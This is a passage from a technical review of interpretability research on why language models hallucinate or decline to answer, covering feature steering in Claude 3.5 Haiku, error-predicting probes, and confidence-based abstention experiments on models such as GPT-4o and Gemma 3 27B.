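If "known answer" features inhibit abstention, then strengthening them should make the model answer the Batkin question, and suppressing them should make it less likely to answer the Jordan question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested both predictions and also changed the other two groups of features. The table gives the main results. Strengths are multiples of the group's activation on whichever of the two questions activates it more.

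| Question | Group changed | Strength | Most likely openings of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | – | apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | known answer | +5 | chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | can't answer | −10 | chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | unknown name | −20 | chess 88%, soccer 2%, hockey 2% |
| Jordan | none | – | basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | known answer | −20 | an opening that leads to "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" or "Underspecified" 91%, "No" 5% |
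| Jordan | can't answer | +20 | apology 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | unknown name | +20 | basketball 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin question replaced the apology with a hallucination. Strengthening the "known answer" group lowered the odds of an apology over "chess" from about 10,000:1 to about 1:6. Chess came first every time, although Lindsey and colleagues call the choice of sport seemingly random. It was also the most likely sport before any intervention, with a probability of 0.01%. The "known answer" features therefore seem to remove the obstacle to answering without adding information about Batkin, so the model gives the sport it already ranked highest.

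For Jordan, suppressing the "known answer" group stopped the model from answering "basketball", but the usual apology was not among its most likely replies. Those replies included "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", which suggest doubt about the question, and "Playoffs", which is a wrong answer. If the model had returned to its default of declining, it should have apologised, as it did for Batkin. Directly activating the "can't answer" features produced an apology slightly more than half the time, which is over-abstention because the model knows Jordan's sport.

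The "unknown name" group had no such effect. At 20 times its level on the Batkin question, the model still answered "basketball" with 99% probability, and the "can't answer" features stayed almost inactive. Stronger steering broke the model before it abstained. Lindsey and colleagues did not expect this result. Their interventions generally had to be very strong compared with the features' ordinary activations, and they conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

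The Batkin result with "unknown name" set to −20 is also hard to interpret as a test of the default. The change reduced the "can't answer" features to 7% of their previous activation, even though the conversation format was unchanged. This doesn't show whether the format alone can keep those features active, because a strength of −20 does more than remove the "unknown name" contribution. In the invented example, it replaces +3 with −60. Setting the group to exactly zero would show how much "can't answer" activation remains with only the conversation format supporting it.

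Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate those of Ferrando and colleagues. Both studies found separate features for known and unknown names, with opposite effects on abstention. But the strengths of those effects are almost reversed. In Gemma 2, steering towards "unknown" made the model abstain even about LeBron James, while steering towards "known" had only a slight average effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering with the "known answer" group readily caused hallucinations, while steering with the "unknown name" group did not make the model abstain about Jordan. The reason for this difference is unclear because the models, features and steering methods all differ. The Haiku results also come from only a few questions, while Ferrando and colleagues averaged theirs over 100.

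### A familiar name and a false paper title

Researchers induced the Batkin hallucinations by intervening on the model. To study one that occurred naturally, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, the model apologised and said it could not confidently name a specific paper without checking. Batson is an interpretability researcher who co-authored the study, so this question has correct answers, unlike the one about Batkin's sport.

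The graph for Batson resembled the one for Batkin. Conversation features and two apparent "unknown name" features activated the "can't answer" group, and no "known answer" features were active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" group at a strength of 5, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still declined to give a title. At 15, the other two groups fell to zero, and the model called him an American author known for "The Batson Principle", an invented work about ethics in business. The change was gradual, with general claims about Batson appearing at a lower strength than the invented title.

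Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy without any intervention, though more weakly. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups. As the researchers suppressed these features, both groups became more active, and the model eventually declined to name a paper. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to inhibit the default, even though the model did not know the answer.

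When the model then declined to answer, its response described Karpathy as having written numerous influential papers and included a question about which of his papers or fields the user meant. Suppressing the "known answer" features evidently did not erase the model's information about who he is.

The model's full original reply casts some doubt on the claim that it did not know the answer. After naming the ImageNet paper, it said that others had primarily written it, then named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-author. The model therefore had a correct answer stored but gave a false one first. Kim and colleagues count knowledge as accessible if the model answers any version of a question correctly, so this knowledge might qualify. The "known answer" features may have correctly indicated that the model knew a paper by Karpathy, and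 the error may have occurred later, when it selected a title.

The example shows that a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact a user asks for. A model whose "known answer" features respond mainly to famous names would make the same mistake about other obscure facts.

Declining based on the name alone can still be a reasonable policy. Suppose a model gets 500 questions about famous people and knows 90% of the answers, and gets 500 about obscure people and knows 10%. If it answers every question about a famous person and declines the rest, it will give 450 correct answers and 50 hallucinations, and decline 50 questions it could have answered correctly. But if the questions about famous people ask for the titles of their papers and the model knows only 40% of the answers, the same policy produces 300 hallucinations.

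Lindsey and colleagues write that the mechanism they found might not reflect a deeper awareness of the model's knowledge, and that the model may only be making a plausible guess about what it knows, based on the people or things in the question. They expect more advanced models to have more sophisticated mechanisms.

The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers combined "known answer" and "known entity" features into one group in their interventions. A better test would pair two questions about each famous person, one that the model reliably answers and one that it never answers correctly. If the "known answer" features were equally active on both, they would track the person rather than the fact. If they were weaker on the second question, the model would have some signal specific to the fact, though perhaps one too weak to reactivate the default "can't answer"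 features.

### Looking for the mechanism in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic soon rebuilt the tools. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describes software for drawing attribution graphs on small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Users had already generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals. Researchers used the software to reproduce many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas first activated features for Texas and then features for naming Austin. The paper's other examples involve tasks such as grammar, spelling and comparing numbers, so they support the method but don't test the abstention mechanism.

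A small forum study, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, comes closer because it uses the same two names. The base model gave "basketball" a 72.8% probability after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", but only 3.4% when the prompt named Batkin, and its top prediction was then golf. The author found 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Jordan and not for Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt. At twice their normal strength, "basketball" rose to 12.5% and became the top prediction. At five times, it fell to 1.6% and the output deteriorated.

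This result differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features specific to Jordan include information about his sport, so adding them to a prompt about Batkin mostly transfers facts from one person to another. In Haiku, steering with the "known answer" group produced the answer "chess", which has nothing to do with Jordan. Gemma's base model also doesn't decline by default, so the study can't test whether such features suppress that default.

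The forum study offers some evidence on whether a small group of features controls recognition in Gemma. Removing all 4,697 Jordan features reduced the prediction of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features reduced it by about as much. Removing 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented people reduced it by only 1.8%. Recognition in this model may therefore depend on many features specific to each person instead of a few shared ones, although a different transcoder might find shared features that this one missed.

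Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used unanswerable questions, such as ones with no definitive answer or ones about a passage that lacks the necessary information. Just before the model's first token, they calculated a margin:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

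The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. On unanswerable questions, the margin was still positive in 27% of cases on average.

Nguyen and colleagues searched for the components responsible by giving every attention head and MLP an adjustable gate and training the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. About 5% of the components mattered in a typical model. Those that promoted answering tended to come earlier than those that promoted abstention. Counting from the first layer, there were more than twice as many answer-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones by 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, and the totals evened out only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues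 conclude that the models build up a commitment to answer, which later abstention signals are often too weak to reverse.

This seems to reverse the order in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default. The findings don't directly conflict, because an unanswerable question differs from a question about an unfamiliar name, and a single attention head or MLP can contain many features with different roles. But one result fits poorly with a default of declining. If the components that promote answering worked by suppressing such a default, removing them should cause more abstentions. Instead, 31.7% of cases flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Removing a whole component also removes everything else it contributes, so this is only weak evidence that these models work differently from Haiku.

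Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined cases where the model refused to answer because of possible harm, and found that changes in attention were central. If attention matters as much when the model lacks knowledge, graphs that hold attention fixed miss part of the mechanism.

None of these experiments examined a newer Claude model, so they don't show whether Anthropic's current models decline by default. Hallucination rates alone can't show this either. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed wrongly on half of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to answer correctly, which could happen in a model that doesn't decline by default, or in one that does but whose "known answer" features activate too easily.

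## Signals that a particular answer will be wrong

Recognizing a name and answering correctly usually go together, but either can happen without the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognized Karpathy's name but answered a question about his papers incorrectly. A signal that predicts errors therefore has to track whether the answer to a particular question will be correct.

| | The model can give the fact | The model can't give the fact |
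|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Charles Darwin's year of birth: 1809 | A. A. Milne's year of birth: 1892 instead of 1882 |
| Unfamiliar name | The country of a small town called Hungerford: the ending "-ford" suggests England | The birthplace of Brenda Johnston: "Portland", a guess |

*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers about Darwin and Milne, which came from Mistral 7B, a small open model. The Brenda Johnston example comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The Hungerford answer is hypothetical. Under Kim and colleagues' test of accessible knowledge, a model that inferred the country from "-ford" would count as knowing it. A detector that only checked whether a name was familiar would approve the wrong answer about Milne and flag the correct one about Hungerford.

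### A latent that is more active before errors

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that predict errors. They used chat models and removed every question the model declined, which left only correct and wrong answers. They read the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, on a token in the marker that opens the model's turn, where the state can reflect both the name and the attribute the question asks about.

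For the entity latents, they had counted how often each latent fired. This time they compared how strongly it fired, because a model may be slightly unsure even of an answer it gets right. They ranked the latents by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (μ_correct − μ_error) / √(σ²_correct / n_correct + σ²_error / n_error)

μ is the latent's average activation, σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of answers. Suppose a latent averages 2 before 400 correct answers and 3 before 400 errors, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. Then t is −1/0.28, or about −3.5, which is negative because the latent is more active before errors. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the two groups overlap so much that the AUROC would be only 0.57 if the activations followed bell curves. Because t grows with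 the number of answers, it can be large even when the latent separates correct answers from errors poorly. The researchers therefore needed to test the chosen latent as a classifier on new questions.

As before, they chose the latent with the best minimum score across entity types. For Gemma 2B IT, a first-generation Gemma chat model, they had an SAE for layer 13 of 18. The best latent there had an AUROC of 0.732. This result covers only films, cities and songs, because the model declined almost every question about players. They found similar latents in Gemma 2 9B.

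In ordinary web text, this latent is most active on reports of missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", a patient whose condition "was not disclosed" or a video game whose platforms were still to be announced. It also raises the probability of words related to the unknown. The latent therefore seems to represent that information is unavailable to someone, and the chat model may use the same representation for its own answers. The experiment did not compare questions about equally familiar names, so the 0.732 could partly reflect how familiar the name is rather than whether the model knows the fact.

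### Predicting correctness from the question alone

Cencerrado and colleagues gave trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the question. After grading the answers, they computed the direction from the mean state for wrong answers to the mean state for correct ones. They then tested whether this direction could predict if the model would answer other kinds of question correctly.

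They compared the direction with two baselines. One was a classifier trained on a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's text, so it had no access to the answering model's state. The other was the confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the answering model stated when asked. They used only trivia questions to find the direction and train the classifier. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

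| Test questions | Internal direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

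On trivia, the text classifier did better than the internal direction for five of the six models. The internal direction did better on new factual subjects, except with Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals. It therefore carries some information that generalises beyond the training questions, at least for facts, but it was nearly useless on the maths problems in GSM8K.

The researchers also learned a separate direction from each dataset. Most of the directions from the smaller datasets were nearly perpendicular to one another, which suggests that they partly captured cues specific to each dataset. The trivia direction transferred best, probably because trivia covers so many subjects. As few as 160 questions were enough to find a usable trivia direction.

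These scores are hard to compare with those of Ferrando and colleagues because Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Some models gave that reply despite the instructions, and the questions that prompted it had the lowest scores, so part of the AUROC may come from predicting abstentions instead of hallucinations. The Milne question had one of the highest scores among wrong answers. Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of confidence, which would explain both observations, but so would a measure of how familiar the name is.

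Similar probes work for programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's first attempt would pass the task's tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

### Flagging invented details in long answers

A prediction made before the answer is of limited use when the reply runs to several paragraphs, because the reply may contain dozens of correct names and one invented citation. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. They asked models for detailed answers about subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to mark each name, date or citation as supported or unsupported,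 and the probes learned to predict those labels.

The researchers tested two kinds of probe. The linear probe reads the state of the unchanged model. The LoRA probe also uses small trained additions to the model's earlier layers, so its higher scores may depend on information that wasn't in the original state. The baselines included entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

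| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, not used in training | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions, not used in training | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was greatest on long answers. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

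The labels contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 false details in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The method also targets invented details, so it can miss a false link between real ones, such as a claim that a real scientist won a real prize when they did not.

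Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the LoRA probe raises many false alarms. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of the real entities in long factual answers, it catches 72% of the invented ones. If 200 of 1,000 entities are invented, it will flag 144 of those and 80 real ones, so more than a third of its warnings will be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop Llama 3.3 70B when it seemed about to give a false answer to a short factual question. The answers it still gave were correct more often, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

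They also had a model read text that another model had written, and applied a probe trained on the reader's own answers. In most cases, the probe's AUROC was within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the reader's own text. The probe can't be detecting the writer's internal uncertainty, because it has access only to the reader's state. Probes on larger models worked better, and text from smaller models was easier to check, which suggests that the reader may partly be checking the text against its own knowledge.

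Other detectors use the model's attention while it answers. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each attention head's weights were from an even spread over earlier tokens. A probe on these measurements predicted correctness on trivia with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85 for three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The measure depends partly on text length, but prompt and answer length predicted correctness no better than chance, or weakly in the wrong direction. *ChainSearch* (2026) trained probes on a synthetic step-by-step reasoning task. The probes predicted the final result better than chance early on, and generally improved as the reasoning continued.

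### What the question gives away

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting whether the model knows the answer. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so a probe that recognises history questions will predict many of its errors. Question type can also help, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how much such clues contribute to error prediction.

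A classifier predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly using only a summary of the question from sBERT, a text encoder whose 22.7 million parameters are too few to store many facts. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the dataset. It scored highest on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, where a probe on Llama's own internal state scored 0.89.

Seo and colleagues then split ParaRel so that the test questions came from different subject areas than the training questions. The sBERT classifier's AUROC fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. Much of the original 0.89 therefore came from recognising the subject area, but the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. They interpret this lead as the contribution of self-awareness. This probably overstates that contribution, because a large model can pick up subtler clues in a question than sBERT can, and subtracting AUROCs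 assumes that the two contributions add up. On questions that call for long answers, the same control reduced the lead from 0.15 to 0.07.

Hallucination rates vary with the relation in the question, even when every subject is invented. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compared these rates across relations, using 3,000 invented subjects and four models. Models hallucinated more on relations that they represent more linearly, meaning that a single linear map comes close to turning any subject's representation into that of the answer. The partial correlation was about 0.68 after controlling for prompt length and name length. The relationship also remained after controlling for how real each name looked. A probe could therefore predict some hallucinations just by detecting which relation is in the question.

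### Comparing a model's state with other models' states

A stricter control replaces sBERT with another language model of similar size. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to two models and trained a probe on each model's state to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Both models can detect the subject area, the type of question and how famous the person in the question is. If the first model's state also contains private information about whether it will succeed, its probe should be more accurate than the second model's.

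On the full test sets, probes on other models usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as probes on the model itself. This was true for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three on maths. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison can hide private information, which is found only in the model itself, because models tend to know the same facts. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal about one model's success also predicts the other's.

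They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own state was now the better predictor in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. On maths questions, it had no such advantage. The advantage on factual questions did not appear in early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network, which fits the idea that the private information comes from recalling the fact.

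This is good evidence against the view that the probes detect only features of the question, but the effect is small. Using a model's own state instead of the best other model's typically raised AUROC by about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For trivia questions on which the models disagreed, the published figures imply that the models' own states had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layers. When the researchers reduced questions to their names and nouns, the predictions kept much of their accuracy, so familiarity with the subject probably explains a large part of the usual scores.

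### Recall and truth

A model's private information about its own recall may not indicate whether its answer is true. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but is closely associated with Chicago, so a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", recalling a real association but applying it to the wrong question. Cheang and colleagues argue that internal states mostly reflect this kind of recall, whether the answer is true or false.

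Researchers gave 12,293 unfinished factual sentences to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they stopped later tokens from attending to the name in the sentence and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because this meant the error depended strongly on the name. They called the rest unassociated hallucinations. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

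| AUROC against correct answers, Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row uses page views, which involve no internal state. They separated unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes did, so the probes' success on those errors may partly reflect how familiar the subject is. Page views did not help identify associated errors, which mostly concern well-known subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up almost a third of the errors in that group.

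*DECK* (2026) found a similar pattern in how consistently models repeat their mistakes. On a small sample of 45 questions about popular subjects, the most common type of error in each of three models was a wrong answer given confidently and repeatedly. This was not the most common type on rare subjects, though models sometimes settled on a common default such as "politician".

The definition of an associated error makes this test especially hard. Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, which guaranteed some similarity to correct answers. They acknowledge this for the attention results and note that changing the state at the name or at the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. The probes' AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so they could still partly separate true answers from false ones with a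 similar origin.

The overlap also limited how well Llama learned to decline questions it would get wrong. After Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

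### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing two answers to the same question is the surest way to rule out clues in the question. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and kept one correct and one wrong answer where both occurred. The questions were about maths and about actors in films. Lu recorded the model's state at the end of each answer, then separately asked the model to judge whether the answer was correct. Lu analysed only the questions where the model was fairly confident in both judgements.

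Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness may learn to track endorsement instead. Correctness and endorsement differ when a model rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one. Suppose the first number in a toy state is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 2 if the model endorses the answer and −2 if it doesn't. Subtracting the state for wrong rejected answers, (−1, −2), from the state for correct endorsed answers, (1, 2), gives a supposed correctness direction of (2, 4). An answer's score is the dot product of its state with this direction. A wrong endorsed answer, (−1, 2), scores 6, while a correct rejected answer, (1, −2), scores −6, because endorsement affects the state more than correctness does.

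Lu found this reversal in real models. After the early layers, directions learned from correct endorsed and wrong rejected answers usually ranked wrong endorsed answers above correct rejected ones. A direction trained only on correctness labels did the same in all eight tests that transferred it between maths and films. When Lu separated the two effects, the endorsement direction transferred above chance in all four models, both from maths to films and from films to maths, while the estimates for the correctness direction were below chance every time. Controlling for answer length and probability did not change the pattern.

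These conflicts come from selected questions on which the model's answers vary and its judgements are firm, so the results don't show how often such conflicts would cause a probe to err in ordinary use. They do show that a direction that tracks what the model would endorse can still transfer to new subjects. Researchers often take such transfer as evidence that a direction represents truth.

### What a score says about self-knowledge

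A probe's score can help predict whether an answer will be wrong. If 30% of answers with a given score were wrong in testing, the answer to a similar question with the same score has about a 30% chance of being wrong. This prediction can be useful even if the score reflects only how famous the question's subject is.

To call the score self-knowledge, we need evidence that the model's state contains information about its own success that the question and other models' states don't provide. Ashuach and colleagues found a little such information for facts and none for maths. The score is even weaker evidence that the model has detected a falsehood. Mistral 7B's Milne answer, 1892, was wrong but scored high, and the score may still have been an accurate measure of confidence, since the model may well have been sure of the date. A readable score also doesn't show that the model uses the same information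 when it decides whether to answer.

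## Confidence and the decision to answer or abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They based their experiment on animal studies in which a rat makes a choice and then either waits for a possible reward or gives up on the trial.

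Their account divides the decision into two stages. The model first forms an answer and some confidence in it, and then compares that confidence with a threshold:

chance of abstaining = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T) / τ))

C is the confidence, T is the threshold and τ sets how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as confidence rises. When C equals T, the chance of abstaining is 50%. If τ is close to zero, the model almost always abstains below the threshold and almost always answers above it. Under this account, a model can abstain more often because its confidence has fallen or because its threshold has risen, and the abstention rate alone can't show which. Kumaran and colleagues present the two stages as a description of what the model computes, not of which layers compute it.

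### Four phases

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions that are hard for language models. Models normally have to write their own answers to these questions, but the researchers made a four-choice test by having a small Gemma model write three wrong options for each one. For the question of who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

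| Phase | What the model had to do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | Measure confidence before abstention is possible |
| 2 | Choose an answer or option 5, which means abstaining | Find the threshold the model applies by itself |
| 3 | The same as phase 2, with steering | Test whether changing confidence changes abstention |
| 4 | Abstain if its confidence is below a stated percentage | Test whether instructions change the threshold |

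The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and they had to reply with just a number. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. The results therefore describe models that abstain fairly often when a prompt encourages it.

The main measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option in phase 1. Raw probabilities from chat models tend to be too high, so the researchers divided the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant, 4.1 for GPT-4o, to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on 1,000 separate questions. If the four options have logits of 8, 4, 0 and 0, dividing by 4.1 lowers the first option's probability from 98% to 60%. The correction never changes which option ranks first.

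### The threshold models apply by themselves

The phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised that "It's better to be safe than sorry". In fact, every question had one. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions and the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
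|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% | 3.3 |
| Qwen 80B | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 67.5% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% | 0.6 |

The last column gives the penalty for which each threshold would be the best choice, using a formula from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero. Answering with confidence c then earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average, which is above zero only if c is higher than λ/(1 + λ). A threshold of 77% is the best choice when λ is about 3.3, so GPT-4o abstained as if a wrong answer lost more than three times as many points as a right answer earned. Gemma's threshold would be the best choice if a wrong answer lost fewer points than a right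 answer earned.

When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. The option to abstain removed about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 34 right ones. The 77% threshold describes how GPT-4o responded to this warning, and would probably be different with another prompt.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted the abstention curve by logistic regression. With confidence as the only predictor, the slope was −4.87, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.2. A curve with this slope and a 50% point of 0.77 gives:

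- at confidence 0.60, 1 / (1 + exp(4.87 × −0.17)), or about 70%
- at confidence 0.90, 1 / (1 + exp(4.87 × 0.13)), or about 35%

The change is gradual, and GPT-4o still abstains on about a third of questions where its confidence is 90%. This calculation does not account for question difficulty.

GPT-4o abstains less as its confidence rises, but the position of the curve is less certain than its slope. For the fit with confidence alone, the published intercept is 2.746, which puts the confidence at which GPT-4o abstains half the time at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The 77% figure matches the larger fit, with its other predictors held at their averages. If 56% is right, the chances of abstaining at 60% and 90% confidence are about 46% and 16%, and the implied penalty for an error is 1.3 instead of 3.3.

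### Rival explanations for abstention

GPT-4o might abstain because a question is hard or has a particular kind of wording, without using its confidence. The larger fit therefore included three other kinds of predictor. Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly across 20 runs with the options in different orders. A retrieval score measured how closely the question matched the Wikipedia articles returned by a search. Ten numbers from a text encoder summarised the question's wording and topic.

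The researchers put all the predictors on the same scale to compare them. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.99, which cut the odds by about 63%. The effects of difficulty, the retrieval score and the strongest wording measure were between 0.10 and 0.11.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the other predictors. The search found no article for 32% of the questions, which were given a retrieval score of zero, and the ten wording measures captured only 23% of the variation in the encoder's output. Seo and colleagues found that a classifier using the full output of a similar encoder could predict many of a model's errors, so a stronger summary of the question might also predict more of its abstentions. Confidence also leaves most of the abstention behaviour unexplained. On a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall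 abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106 and all the predictors together scored 0.139.

### Steering Gemma's confidence

A correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They recorded its internal state at the last token of the phase 2 prompt, on questions separate from the test. They kept only the questions it answered correctly, so that the direction would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question they calculated a margin:

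margin = highest confidence in any of the four answers − confidence in abstaining

They selected 25 questions from those with the highest margins and 25 from those with the lowest, balanced so that no option number was much more common than the others. The steering vector was the difference in means between the high-margin and low-margin questions. They scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual-stream state and multiplied it by 0.5 to 2 in either direction.

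Even the strongest push was therefore only 6% of the length of the state, less than a thirtieth of the relative size of the pushes Ferrando and colleagues used. A small push is more likely to keep the model within its natural range, but doesn't guarantee it.

Steering had its strongest effect around layer 31 of 62. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and accuracy among the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The table gives these figures as counts. The steering tests used 500 of the 1,000 questions, but the row without steering covers all 1,000.

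| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence steering | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |
| No steering | 41.6 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| High-confidence steering | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |

Steering Gemma towards high confidence raised the number of right answers from about 20 to 50 and the number of wrong answers from about 14 to 43. The additional right answers show that steering removed a great deal of over-abstention. Steering towards low confidence had the opposite effects, so a developer who used it to reduce hallucinations would remove slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

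Accuracy fell by just 5.5 percentage points, although only about half of the additional answers were right. That is better than the 25% expected from random guessing and not much worse than the 59.2% Gemma achieved on the questions it still answered under low-confidence steering. Gemma was therefore only slightly selective about which questions to give up, and steering mainly changed how readily it answered. If a wrong answer loses one point, the two steering extremes have almost the same score, 6 and 7 points per 100 questions.

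Steering Gemma towards high confidence added about 8 right and 12 wrong answers compared with no steering. These differences are rough because the two sets of questions are not identical, but they suggest that making Gemma more confident than usual adds more errors than correct answers.

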